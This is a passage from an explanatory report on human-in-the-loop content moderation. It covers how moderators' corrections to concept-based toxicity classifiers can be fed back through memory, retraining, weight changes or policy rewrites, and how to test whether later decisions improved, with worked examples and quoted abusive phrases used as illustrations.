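| A direct attack with otherwise the same values | Quotation 0.9 instead of 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Keeping abuse |
| The same attack | Threat 0.9 instead of 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.90 | Removing the post for a partly wrong reason |

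All three arms must show the same faulty score for a given post, or moderators in the score-only arm would get better advice and the comparison would be unfair. Both concept arms must also show the same wrong concept value. The platform should use its classifier's real mistakes where it has enough of them, and keep errors about as common as they are in normal work. If half the quotation values were wrong, moderators would soon learn to ignore them.

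The main result would be the share of correct final decisions, reported separately for each kind of planted error and for posts with correct values. The platform should also measure time per post and ask moderators in every arm to explain a sample of their decisions. In the editable arm, it should count how many wrong values moderators fixed and how many correct ones they changed. The number of moderators and posts needed depends on the smallest improvement the platform wants to detect.

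Moderators in the editable arm could over-rely on the classifier in a different way. After correcting the quotation value and seeing the score change, they may trust the new score too much. The test should therefore include some posts whose scores are still misleading once every value is right, like the quoted message that still scored 0.67 after a careful moderator made three accurate corrections. If moderators in this arm follow the recomputed score more often than moderators in the second arm override the original one, feeling that they have fixed the classifier may be doing harm.

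| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both concept arms beat the score-only arm by the same amount | Seeing the concepts improves decisions, and editing adds nothing to them. |
| The editable arm does best, mainly on posts with planted errors | Editing helps moderators catch the classifier's mistakes. |
| Both concept arms do worse than the score-only arm on planted errors | Wrong concept values persuade moderators. |
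| Moderators fix many values but decide no better | The weights are wrong, a concept is missing, or moderators could already see past the faulty score. |

A platform could also measure the strain on moderators, which *HateBuffer* examined alongside performance in a simulated moderation task. Checking concepts might make the work more tiring, because moderators have to study posts they could otherwise have dismissed at a glance. Softening the text, as *HateBuffer* does, might reduce the strain, but a rewritten post could lose the quotation marks or wording that a moderator needs to judge a concept. A trial that combined concept checking with softened text would have to let moderators open the original post, and to record how often they did.

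## Feeding corrections back into the system

Correcting a concept changes the score of one post but does not change the classifier. When the moderator set quotation to 1 on the post in which a user quoted abuse they had received ("You lot are a bloody disease, go back where you came from"), the post reappeared. If a second user posts the same complaint an hour later, the classifier will again give quotation a value of 0.1 and the site will hide that post too. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) make the same point about image classifiers in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. Editing concept values fixes individual errors, but the underlying flaw causes more errors on new images. For the classifier to learn from corrections, the platform has to add a mechanism that uses them.

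The table matches five such mechanisms to the kinds of disagreement that moderators can record.

| Mechanism | What it changes | Disagreement it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past corrections | Concept values of similar posts | Wrong value |
| Retraining the concept predictor | Concept values of all posts | Wrong value |
| Changing the weights | How much each concept counts | Wrong weight |
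| Removing a concept, or training on words that people mark | The evidence the classifier relies on | Wrong weight, if the concept shouldn't count at all; wrong values caused by misleading words |
| Rewriting the policy text | The definitions a language model reads | Wrong rule, once the policy's owner agrees; wrong values caused by a vague definition |

When moderators mark overrides "no concept for this", somebody has to read the notes, name the missing concept and define it, because none of these methods creates a new concept from those overrides. The platform can then collect labelled examples or give the definition to a language model. Either way, the new concept also needs a weight.

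### Reusing a correction on similar posts

In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann and colleagues add a memory to a finished concept bottleneck model. It works as follows:

1. When someone corrects an item, the system saves the corrected values together with the item's *encoding*, the list of numbers that the concept predictor computes just before its last layer.
2. When a new item arrives, the system computes its encoding and finds the nearest saved one, using ordinary straight-line distance.
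3. If the distance is within a set limit, the system copies the saved correction to the new item. Otherwise it leaves the predicted values alone.
4. The final step computes the decision from the resulting values.

The limit determines how far each correction reaches. Steinmann and colleagues choose the largest limit that keeps decisions on labelled data at least as accurate as they would be without the memory. They test only the decisions, so a wrong concept value could still spread if it didn't change them.

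The tests of the memory used images and simulated corrections that were always right. One task was to identify birds. The other two were to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, with the digit itself as the concept. In one digit task the training data contained very few nines, and in the other the colours were misleading. The last column shows the same classifier after further training on the data that supplied the corrections.

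| Task | Classifier alone | With memory | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, few nines | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

On the images where the system reused a correction, accuracy rose from 5% to 89% for birds and from 20% to 86% for the coloured digits. The overall gains are much smaller because the memory rarely held a correction close enough to reuse. Judging from the averages, the system reused one on about 5% of the birds and 10% of the coloured digits.

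The bird test also favoured the system, because the memory held corrections for the original photographs and the new images were copies of those photographs with changed colours, blurring or noise. The nearest equivalent in moderation is a copied message with a few characters changed. Handling such copies is still useful, since people do paste the same abuse under many posts, but the test gives little evidence about whether a correction would transfer to a new sentence.

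The memory can fail on quotation. Suppose that encodings have only two numbers, and that the complaint about the abusive message is at (2.0, 0.3). Someone else now posts the abusive message as a direct attack, and its encoding is (2.1, 0.1), a distance of 0.22 from the complaint. If the limit is 0.5, the system sets quotation to 1 for the attack. If its other values match the complaint's, the attack's score drops from 0.83 to 0.34 and the site shows it. The classifier missed the quotation in the complaint because its encoding barely separates quoted abuse from direct abuse, and the memory uses that same encoding to measure similarity.

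A platform could measure similarity with a different text model. It could also use the memory to alert a moderator instead of copying the value. Steinmann and colleagues also tested this use by flagging images close to known mistakes. On ordinary bird photographs, the memory was about as good at finding errors as the classifier's own confidence. On the digits with misleading colours, it was much better, scoring 0.83 against 0.66 for confidence, where 0.5 is chance. Such alerts could help with quotation, where the classifier is often confidently wrong.

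*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that also reuses past cases, but it stores moderators' labels rather than concept values. Each case has its own similarity threshold, chosen for its effect on how many violations the system catches and how many safe posts it flags. A retrieved case counts as one vote, and only if the new post meets that case's threshold. Separate thresholds would suit concept corrections too. A correction that marks a word as profanity can safely apply to many posts. A correction to the quotation concept should perhaps apply only to near copies, and only if a check confirms that the new post also attributes the words to someone.

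### Retraining the concept predictor

A memory works around the concept predictor's mistakes, whereas retraining is meant to remove them. The platform continues training this predictor, the function g from text to concept values, on a mix of the original training data and posts whose concept values moderators have corrected or confirmed. It then tests the new version on posts from neither set.

The last column of the table above gives some evidence that this can work. Further training helped most on the digits with misleading colours, where it raised the share of correct concept values from 87% to 95%. The memory only raised it to 88%. On the birds, however, the memory produced better concept values (98.7% correct, compared with 96.2% after further training) but worse decisions. A platform that measured only concept values or only decisions could therefore pick the wrong mechanism. The experiments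 don't show how well retraining works with real moderators' corrections to text.

Those corrections may be poor training data. If 1,000 posts had 100 wrong quotation values, and moderators edited the values at the rates that Bogani and colleagues measured for emails, 159 would be wrong afterwards. Retraining on the edited values would teach the classifier new mistakes, so a platform needs to measure its moderators' error rates first.

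Even accurate corrections come from an unrepresentative sample. Moderators mostly see posts that scored above the threshold, so nearly all their corrections to the quotation value raise it. If the platform trained only on changed values, the classifier could learn to give every post a high quotation value, including direct attacks. The training data should include posts where a moderator confirmed that the author wasn't quoting anyone, and some randomly chosen posts that never reached the queue.

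Better concept values may not improve the score straight away. If f, the function that computes the score, learned from unreliable values for the quotation concept, it may give quotation so little weight that the site keeps hiding the post until somebody retrains f.

Steinmann and colleagues describe memory and retraining as complementary. A correction stored in memory can take effect at once, and an engineer can inspect it and delete it if it is wrong. Removing a bad example's influence from a retrained network is much harder. One sensible schedule would be to add checked corrections to the memory during the week and retrain every few months on those that have survived review.

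### Changing how much a concept counts

If all the concept values are right and the score is still wrong, neither of those mechanisms helps. The weights have to change, and the gate that Ranjbar and colleagues trained for their toxicity classifier shows one way to do it cheaply. They froze the finished classifier and multiplied each concept's contribution by a new number:

toxicity output = Σ (concept value × weight × gate) + bias + small bias correction

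The logistic function then turns this output into a score. A gate of 1 leaves a concept's influence unchanged, and a gate of 0.5 halves it. The gates start near 1, and training penalizes large changes to them. Ranjbar and colleagues trained them to preserve the original predictions, reduce false alarms on comments that mention identities, and make the output less sensitive to swapping one identity term for another.

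The gate roughly halved the average change in output after such a swap, while the F1 score for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698. It reduced errors on harmless mentions of a group but made some attacks on groups harder to catch. Ranjbar and colleagues measured how often the classifier ranks a toxic comment below a harmless one. This share fell from 9.6% to 6.6% when only the harmless comment mentioned an identity, but rose from 3.0% to 4.9% when only the toxic comment did.

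No moderator supplied the signal for these changes, which came from labelled comments and the swapped terms. A platform could instead learn from overrides marked "values right, score wrong", but a single override doesn't identify which weight is wrong. The standard update for a formula like the one that scored the quoted message is

new weight = old weight − rate × (score − correct decision) × concept value

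where the correct decision is 0 for "keep" and 1 for "remove". After the thorough moderator set insult, identity attack and quotation to 1, the post still scored 0.67, and suppose the moderator then overrode the score. With a rate of 0.5, one update gives:

| Term | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3 | −3.33 |
| Insult | 2.5 | 2.17 |
| Threat | 4 | 4 |
| Identity attack | 3.5 | 3.17 |
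| Profanity | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Quotation | −2.5 | −2.83 |

The post now scores 0.33, as the moderator wanted. But the update also affects other comments. One with an insult value of 0.9, an identity attack value of 0.3 and no quotation falls from 0.57 to 0.39, so the site stops hiding it. The moderator meant that quotation should count for more, but the update also made insults and identity attacks count for less.

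Training on direct attacks that moderators rightly removed would correct this. The quotation value for these posts is 0, so they push the other weights back up without changing quotation's new weight. The platform therefore has to train on confirmed decisions as well as overrides. It should also test new weights on archived posts before using them.

### Removing a misleading concept

Sometimes a concept shouldn't affect the decision at all. A hypothetical classifier with a concept for "mentions immigration" might treat it as evidence of abuse because many abusive comments in its training data were about immigration. Enouen and Galhotra found that deleting such a concept can make things worse. Other concepts may carry the same information, and the classifier may have made little use of better evidence while it relied on the deleted concept.

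Their method, CBDebug, starts with a person marking the concepts to remove. The system then goes through these steps:

1. It records how strongly each marked concept applies to every training example.
2. It gives each example a weight, so that the marked concepts no longer predict the label.
3. It alters some of the examples that fit the misleading pattern, without changing their labels.
4. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered examples.

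To find the weights, Enouen and Galhotra copy the data and shuffle the labels in the copy, which breaks any link between label and concept. They train a small model to estimate the probability p that an example comes from the shuffled copy, then give the example a weight of p / (1 − p).

Suppose 1,000 training comments include 100 about immigration, of which 50 are toxic, and 900 about other topics, of which 50 are toxic. If toxicity were unrelated to topic, 10% of each group would be toxic. We would then expect 10 toxic comments about immigration instead of 50, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 10/50 = 0.2. We would expect 90 harmless comments about immigration instead of 50, so each of those gets a weight of 90/50 = 1.8. After the other 900 comments are weighted the same way, immigration no longer predicts toxicity.

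Six people tested the method on image classifiers. In the clearest case, a converted model of the kind Yuksekgonul and colleagues built had to tell waterbirds from land birds and had learned to rely on the background. Its accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds photographed on land, was:

| Treatment | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Removing the marked concepts | 13.9% |
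| Removing them and retraining normally | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% |

Ordinary retraining brought the problem back, because the model replaced the concepts people had removed, such as "beach" and "lake", with "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug's results varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points in this test. In the other three tests with these users, it gained only 5 to 8 points. Enouen and Galhotra also warn that inaccurate or hostile feedback can undo the gains.

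CBDebug would also be harder to apply to text. It alters images by mixing in a picture of the unwanted concept, such as bamboo, but adding a group's name to an insult can turn it into an attack on that group, which would make the old label wrong. The method also assumes that a concept is misleading for the whole task. "Mentions a protected characteristic" causes false alarms, but it is also essential to the rule against dehumanising comparisons, so a platform can't simply remove it.

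An older approach keeps group names in the text and discourages the classifier from relying on them alone. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, drew up a list of 25 words such as "Muslim" and "black" and added a penalty to the training of a BERT classifier:

total error = classification error + α × Σ (importance of each listed word)²

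A word's importance is the average change in the hate score when the word is masked, measured across different surrounding words. Kennedy and colleagues trained the classifier on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They also ran it on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the listed words, and counted every flagged article as a false alarm.

| Method | F1 on Gab posts | Articles wrongly flagged |
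|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 9.9% |

With the strong penalty, false alarms fell by more than half. The small differences in F1 between the penalised and unchanged classifiers were within the variation between training runs. Deleting the words prevented about as many false alarms but made the classifier miss more hate speech. In this experiment, people supplied one list of words instead of explaining individual posts, and the same penalty applied wherever those words occurred.

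*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation*, a July 2026 preprint not yet peer-reviewed, trains a model with a penalty that grows the more the words the model relies on differ from those annotators marked as reasons for their labels. On HateXplain, a dataset with such marks, this raised macro-F1 from 0.82 to 0.84 at best. False alarms on posts that mention identity groups also fell, though not for every group. The best penalty strength was 100 times lower on a second dataset with noisier text and weaker explanations, so a platform shouldn't assume that one setting will suit all its communities.

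Moderators didn't take part in that study, but a platform could collect the same kind of data by asking them to mark words in difficult posts. Moderators would also need to mark the words that justify keeping a post. In the vermin comment, "he told my sister" matters as much as "vermin" because it shows that the abuse is quoted, and a classifier trained only on marked abuse wouldn't learn from those marks to recognize quotation.

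### Rewriting the policy

If a language model reads the platform's policy along with each post, the platform can change how posts are classified by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. Willner (2026) argues in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that platforms then no longer have to wait weeks or months for new training data whenever a rule changes. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he co-founded Zentropi, a start-up that sells such a system.

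Suppose moderators keep disagreeing about whether "should be driven out of town" is a threat. The policy's owner reads the disputed posts and drafts a new sentence for the policy: "A call to expel a group is a threat even if it doesn't mention violence." Before adopting it, the platform should run the model with the old and new policies on archived posts and compare the results. The new sentence might also cover "Deport foreign criminals", which the owner may not have intended. Once the platform adopts the sentence, the model receives it with every post.

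Willner's own example is a classifier for requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. He described what he wanted to catch and supplied examples. The first draft took half an hour, and working on difficult cases took another half an hour. He says it performs well on the examples, which came from X, but he hasn't tested it on a second dataset and expects lower accuracy on one. His classifier shows how quickly someone can write a rule for a fairly distinctive kind of request, but insults and dehumanising comparisons depend much more on context.

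The system runs on a small language model with 9 billion parameters. *CoPE* (2025), the paper about this model, reports that it was trained on contradictory policies so that it would follow the text it was given. This addresses a weakness of general models, which Willner says tend to classify posts in line with their own safety training. Rewriting the policy achieves nothing if the model doesn't apply the new sentence about expulsion. Willner says the small model matches GPT-4o, which newer general models have since overtaken.

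Willner concedes that highly subjective categories may not work, that performance in many languages is hard to test, and that writing clear policies becomes the new bottleneck. Corrections also don't update the policy automatically. *CoPE* leaves a systematic feedback loop with moderators' judgments and users' appeals to future work, so for now someone has to read the log and work out which policy sentence would have prevented the mistakes.

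Rewriting the policy also can't fix every wrong concept value. If the policy already exempts quotations and the model misses "he told my sister", another sentence about quotations may not help. And if the model goes straight from the policy to a verdict, moderators have no concept values to correct. A platform could keep both policy rewrites and correctable values by giving the model a separate definition for each concept, similar to what the adjective model allows, and computing the score from the resulting values. After each rewrite, the platform would then have to check both the concept values and the decisions against moderators' labels.

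### Contradictory corrections

Until the policy's owner decides whether calls for expulsion count as threats, the log may contain both answers. One moderator has set threat to 1 for "They should be driven out of town" and another has set it to 0 for "Drive them out of this town". The memory in Steinmann and colleagues' system copies only the nearest correction, so a third version of the sentence could get either value depending on trivial differences in wording. Steinmann and colleagues suggest combining several similar corrections as future work. Retraining on both answers would push the predicted value towards the middle. That value would reflect uncertainty about the rule, but a moderator might read it as uncertainty about the post.

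When moderators' corrections conflict, the platform should first find out why. A majority vote would make the system more consistent, but the majority could still be wrong. If one moderator saw the whole thread and the other saw only the post, the platform should probably use the correction from the one who saw the thread. If they read the same evidence but applied different definitions, the platform should add a sentence to the policy that settles the definition, and keep both corrections out of the memory and the training data until then.

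In *Case as Judge*, cases from daily operation go into such a waiting area, a separate store that the system doesn't search when it makes decisions. Moderators audit a sample of them under the current policy, and a batch can enter the library only if at least 95% of the sampled labels agree with the reviewers' judgments. Twenty senior moderators labelled the system's first cases over five rounds, with a double-blind review of a random 10% each time. If agreement in a batch was 95% or lower, they revised the labels and reviewed them again.

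An overall agreement rate of 95% on concept values could hide a serious problem. If only 3% of posts quote someone, a batch could have every quotation mislabelled and still reach 97% agreement on the quotation concept. The audit should therefore measure agreement separately for posts where a concept applies and posts where it doesn't. The sample also has to be large enough, because if reviewers agree with 95 of 100 sampled labels, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%.

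Not every concept will reach 95%. PLEAD's annotators fell well short of that when choosing among its slots, even after training. If a concept repeatedly falls short, the platform can rewrite its definition, show moderators more context, or keep applying each correction to one post only.

### New slang and new rules

Language changes faster than most platforms retrain their classifiers. Suppose users on one site start calling refugees "parcels". A moderator sees "Send the parcels back" under a story about asylum and raises the identity attack value. A memory could apply this correction to similar posts within minutes, while retraining would take longer and need more examples. But if the encoding reflects only the ordinary meaning of "parcels", the memory could also apply it to "I had to send the parcels back, wrong size". Adding "parcels" to a list of slurs in the policy would cause the same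 error unless the entry described the context.

A stored correction that treats a slur as an insult can become outdated when the people the slur targets reclaim it. A platform could give each correction a review date and check the most frequently reused ones first. When moderators start reversing the value the system copies from a correction, the system should stop using that correction until somebody has reviewed it.

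Platforms can track changes in policy more easily than changes in language, because they know when a policy changes. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) points out that the same expression may receive different decisions under different normative frameworks, so a stored "keep" may become wrong when the policy changes. Concept corrections can last longer. Suppose a site that used to allow quoted slurs decides to hide them. The correction "this post quotes someone" is still true, and only the weight or rule that uses it has to change. A log of overrides wouldn't show which "keep" decisions depended on quotation.

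This advantage disappears if the concept's definition changes, so the platform should use the policy version in the log to retire the affected entries before the new rule takes effect.

### Mistaken and hostile reviewers

A wrong correction stored in the system's memory could affect thousands of posts instead of one. If a moderator marks a widely copied threat as a quotation, by mistake or on purpose, the site might show every copy. Steinmann and colleagues assume that people's corrections are right, but acknowledge that a malicious user could fill the memory with false ones. They note that an engineer can at least inspect the memory, trace the wrong decisions to one entry and delete it.

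In retraining, one false correction among many thousands of labels usually matters less, except for rare concepts. PLEAD has only 40 posts that fill the negative-stance slot, so 20 false additions would make up a third of the examples. A few moderators working together could change what the classifier learns about counterspeech without noticeably affecting the overall statistics. Edits to weights, concepts and policy text affect every post at once, so it makes sense to require a second person's approval and keep the previous version ready.

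Corrections written as arguments can introduce errors. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* that reviewers' rebuttals can persuade language models to abandon correct judgments about hate speech.

A platform can limit the damage from mistaken corrections by applying each correction more widely as the evidence for it grows. At first, a correction changes only the post under review. After a second moderator independently gives the same answer, the system can apply it to near copies of the post. The correction enters the training data only after an audit. Senior staff can also add posts with agreed concept values to the review queue, to estimate how often each moderator is wrong about each concept. A moderator might be excellent at recognising threats but unreliable about irony, so a single reliability score per person would lead the platform to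 discount good corrections.

When a decision is appealed, the platform should feed the reviewer's finding back into the system, not the claims of the post's author or the person who reported it.

A moderator who disagrees with the majority may still be acting in good faith, though. Suppose only one of ten moderators belongs to a group that has reclaimed a slur, and that moderator keeps setting "reclaimed slur" to 1 where the others leave it at 0. A filter that discounts unusual reviewers would discard the corrections most useful for improving the classifier. Before a platform lowers a moderator's influence, someone who knows how the group uses the word should read a sample of the disputed posts.

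## Measuring whether later decisions improved

Moderators' corrections to a classifier can help in three ways. Take the post whose author quoted an abusive message, which the site hid until a moderator set quotation to 1. The moderator may have made the right decision about that post. The classifier, once updated with the corrections, may do better on next month's posts that quote abuse. The moderator may also have become better at noticing quotations unaided after weeks of checking for them. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own data.

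| Claim | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| The corrected post now has the right outcome | A second judgment of that post by someone who hasn't seen the correction |
| The classifier judges similar later posts better | Independent judgments of new posts, with the updated classifier compared to the old one |
| Moderators judge better | Their decisions on new posts with no concept values on screen, before and after months of correcting, compared with colleagues who only ever saw scores |

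The moderators need a comparison group because practice alone may improve their decisions.

Even the claim about the corrected post needs checking, because a second review doesn't always help. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly picked 5–10% of its draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent the cases back.

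The claim about later posts matters most for the platform as a whole. Verfassungsblog argues that human review of complaints should aim to improve the automated system as well as correct individual decisions. A platform that justifies its review this way needs evidence from posts where nobody has yet corrected the system's decision.

A change in a model's score after its training labels are corrected doesn't show how it would do on new posts if the test labels were corrected too. In *Toxicity Inspector* (Althunayan, Bahlas and colleagues, 2023), an expert corrected the labels of a hate speech dataset in five rounds, with new models trained after each. On English comments, the F1 score of one simple model rose from 52 to 71, but the expert had corrected the test labels as well as the training labels, so the models were scored against different labels. In a second run, which started from Perspective's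 labels, the same kind of model fell from 75 to 71, although the labels were presumably getting better.

### What a falling override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of reviewed posts on which moderators reverse the classifier's decision. It is already in the log, and a better classifier would lower it, but it can also fall for other reasons. Tired moderators may accept whatever the screen recommends, a form of over-reliance that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. The posts may also have changed, for instance because a news story that attracted thousands of sarcastic comments has died down. And when a platform first introduces editable concepts, the rate may drop at once because moderators now fix some wrong decisions by correcting a concept's value instead of overriding the decision.

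In this invented example, the override rate falls by more than half while the decisions get worse:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations by the classifier | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong recommendations that moderators overrode | 90 | 45 |
| Right recommendations that moderators overrode | 20 | 5 |
| **Override rate** | **11%** | **5%** |
| **Wrong final decisions** | **5%** | **8%** |

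Moderators caught half as many of the classifier's mistakes in June as in January, even though the classifier hadn't changed. Checking only the overrides would make June look better, because 90% of them were right, compared with 82% in January.

In the experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times, so the experts agreed with the AI more often but were also wrong slightly more often.

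A rising override rate is just as ambiguous. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) gives examples of good and bad overrides. Staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors, while judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates.

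A platform can learn more from successful appeals, but they only establish a minimum error rate. Suppose it removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If the reversals are right, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta and present only theory, show that such a count can prove that a platform missed its target. If the target was at most 3% wrong removals, the platform missed it unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken. But a low count doesn't prove that the platform met its target, because many people whose posts are removed never appeal. If reversals fell from 2% to 1% of removals after an update, the true error rate could still have risen. The platform also has to match each reversal to the date of the original removal, or it will attribute the old classifier's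 mistakes to the updated one.

### Abuse that moderators never see

Moderators mostly see posts that the classifier flagged or readers reported. If the classifier gives "Send the parcels back" a score of 0.1 and nobody reports it, the missed slur never enters the corrections or the override rate. This is the problem of *selective labels*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as past decisions hiding the true outcome of some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have turned up for trial. Platforms are better off than courts because someone can still read the unflagged post.

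If nobody checks the comments a classifier didn't flag, an update that misses more abuse can look like an improvement. Suppose a site gets 100,000 comments a month, of which 2,000 are abusive. The old classifier flags 1,500 comments, 1,000 of them abusive. The updated one flags 700, 600 of them abusive. Moderators now see one false alarm in every seven flagged comments instead of one in three, and will probably say the classifier has improved. But it misses 1,400 abusive comments instead of 1,000, and it makes 1,500 mistakes in total, the same as before.

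The social network Bluesky appears to miss most harmful posts, even though most of the posts it labels are harmful. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited it from outside, using the moderation labels it publishes. The annotators judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled in 2025, drawn about equally from nine categories of harm, and considered 83.7% of them harmful. Among 1,000 random posts, they found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled only six. All six were among the ten posts in categories that software labels automatically, such as pornography. Bluesky had labelled none of the other 17, which were in categories that rely mainly on people, such as rudeness, intolerance and threats. With only 27 harmful posts, the estimate is rough, and Bluesky could plausibly catch anywhere from 10% to 40% of harmful posts. The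 annotators also judged each post without its thread.

A platform can't make up for missing reviews by counting every unreviewed post as harmless. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) warns that this assumption carries the reviewers' biases into the algorithm. Statistical corrections don't help much either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates only by assuming, among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of selection. A review threshold breaks that assumption, because unreported posts that score below it have no chance of reaching a moderator.

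The remedy is to have people judge a random sample of unflagged posts without seeing the model's output. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows that seeing it can change their judgments. Crowdworkers marked the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines, and the researchers graded GPT-4 against the majority's labels. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from crowdworkers who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from another group who had seen its suggestions first, though its answers were the same both times. The judges should therefore start from only the post, its thread and the policy, as an appeal reviewer does.

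Abuse is rare, so most of a purely random sample will be harmless. Pinterest deals with this by sampling risky items more often, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of being sampled. The analysis weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, so a violation with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts ten times as much as one with a 1-in-100 chance. Pinterest has run this daily for over a year, and the results correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports are a poor substitute for sampling. A drawback for toxicity is that abuse the classifier fails to recognise gets a low risk score, so it is rarely sampled,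 and when it is, a single post can change the whole estimate.

Pinterest has a language model judge the sample, which is cheaper but introduces errors of its own. When one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000 will produce about as many false detections as true ones. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this if they know how often the model is wrong:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

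If the model flags 3% of items as violations, wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and detects 90% of real violations, the true share of violations is about 2.2%. But in a test of concept corrections, people should judge at least part of the sample, because a language model that fails to recognize the same quotations as the classifier would count the classifier's mistakes as correct.

### Comparing the update with a frozen copy

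It is hard to judge an update by comparing errors before and after it. For example, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the US within a few months, partly by requiring more confidence before removing a post. Appeals and restored posts also fell. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the increase to a spike in March, which may be right, but without a comparison group outsiders can't tell whether the stricter thresholds contributed.

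Later that year, the way bullying was measured changed too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes another rise in bullying largely to new reviewer training, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI tools will help measure prevalence starting with the next reports, which could shift the figures again.

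A randomised test avoids these problems because both versions of the classifier face the same news, the same users and the same judges:

1. Before the update, the platform saves a frozen copy of the classifier.
2. It randomly assigns each new post to the updated classifier or the frozen copy.
3. It draws a random sample from each half, including posts that nobody flagged.
4. People judge the sampled posts under the written policy, without knowing which version handled them or what it decided.
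5. The platform compares the two error rates, first for the classifier's own decisions and then for the final decisions after any review.

If removing a comment is likely to change the replies below it, the platform should assign whole threads, rather than single posts, to the updated and non-updated halves. Only the updated half must have access to any memory of past corrections.

The sample size depends on the improvement the platform wants to detect. Suppose the frozen copy is wrong on 10% of posts and the platform hopes that the update lowers this to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs

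n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200 posts

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At the Snapchat moderators' pace of 18 seconds per post, one person could judge all 6,400 posts in about 32 hours.

Differences in strictness between judges can increase the required sample, because 100 judgments by one person contain less information than one judgment each by 100 people. If each judge saw 100 posts from only one half, and judgments by the same person had a correlation of 0.02, the required sample would grow by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about three. Giving every judge an equal mix from both halves removes most of this problem, because a strict judge is then strict about both. Judges' mistakes also make the difference harder to detect. If they are wrong on a random 5% of posts, the error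 rates will appear to be 14% and 12.2%, and each half will need about 5,500 posts.

Missed abuse is harder to measure because it's rarer. In the Bluesky audit, it made up about 2% of random posts. Detecting the same one-fifth fall, from 2% to 1.6%, would take about 17,000 posts per half, unless the platform samples risky posts more often and reweights them.

A platform can compare just the classifiers' own decisions with less human review by running both versions on the same posts. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so people need to judge only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 5% of posts, detecting the same fall from 10% to 8% takes about 1,000 posts, of which people would judge about 50. A platform could do this before every update and save the randomised test for major ones. This comparison can't show how moderators respond to the new scores, so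 it doesn't establish that final decisions improved.

The results should list errors separately for each concept, each language and each group that posts mention, because an average can hide large differences. In the Bluesky audit, annotators agreed with all of the "porn" labels they checked but with only 51% of the "rude" ones. A sample that is large enough overall may be far too small for this breakdown. If 5% of posts mention a group, a half containing 3,200 posts includes only 160 that mention it, which is enough to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to about 2.5%, but not a smaller fall. The platform should therefore sample extra posts from the languages and groups it is most concerned about.

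### Concept corrections or plain labels

If the updated classifier outperforms the frozen copy, that would show that the corrections helped, but any newly labelled posts might have helped as much. To find out what the reasons add, the platform needs a third version, updated on the same posts with only "keep" or "remove" labels. It would then randomly assign new posts among the three versions.

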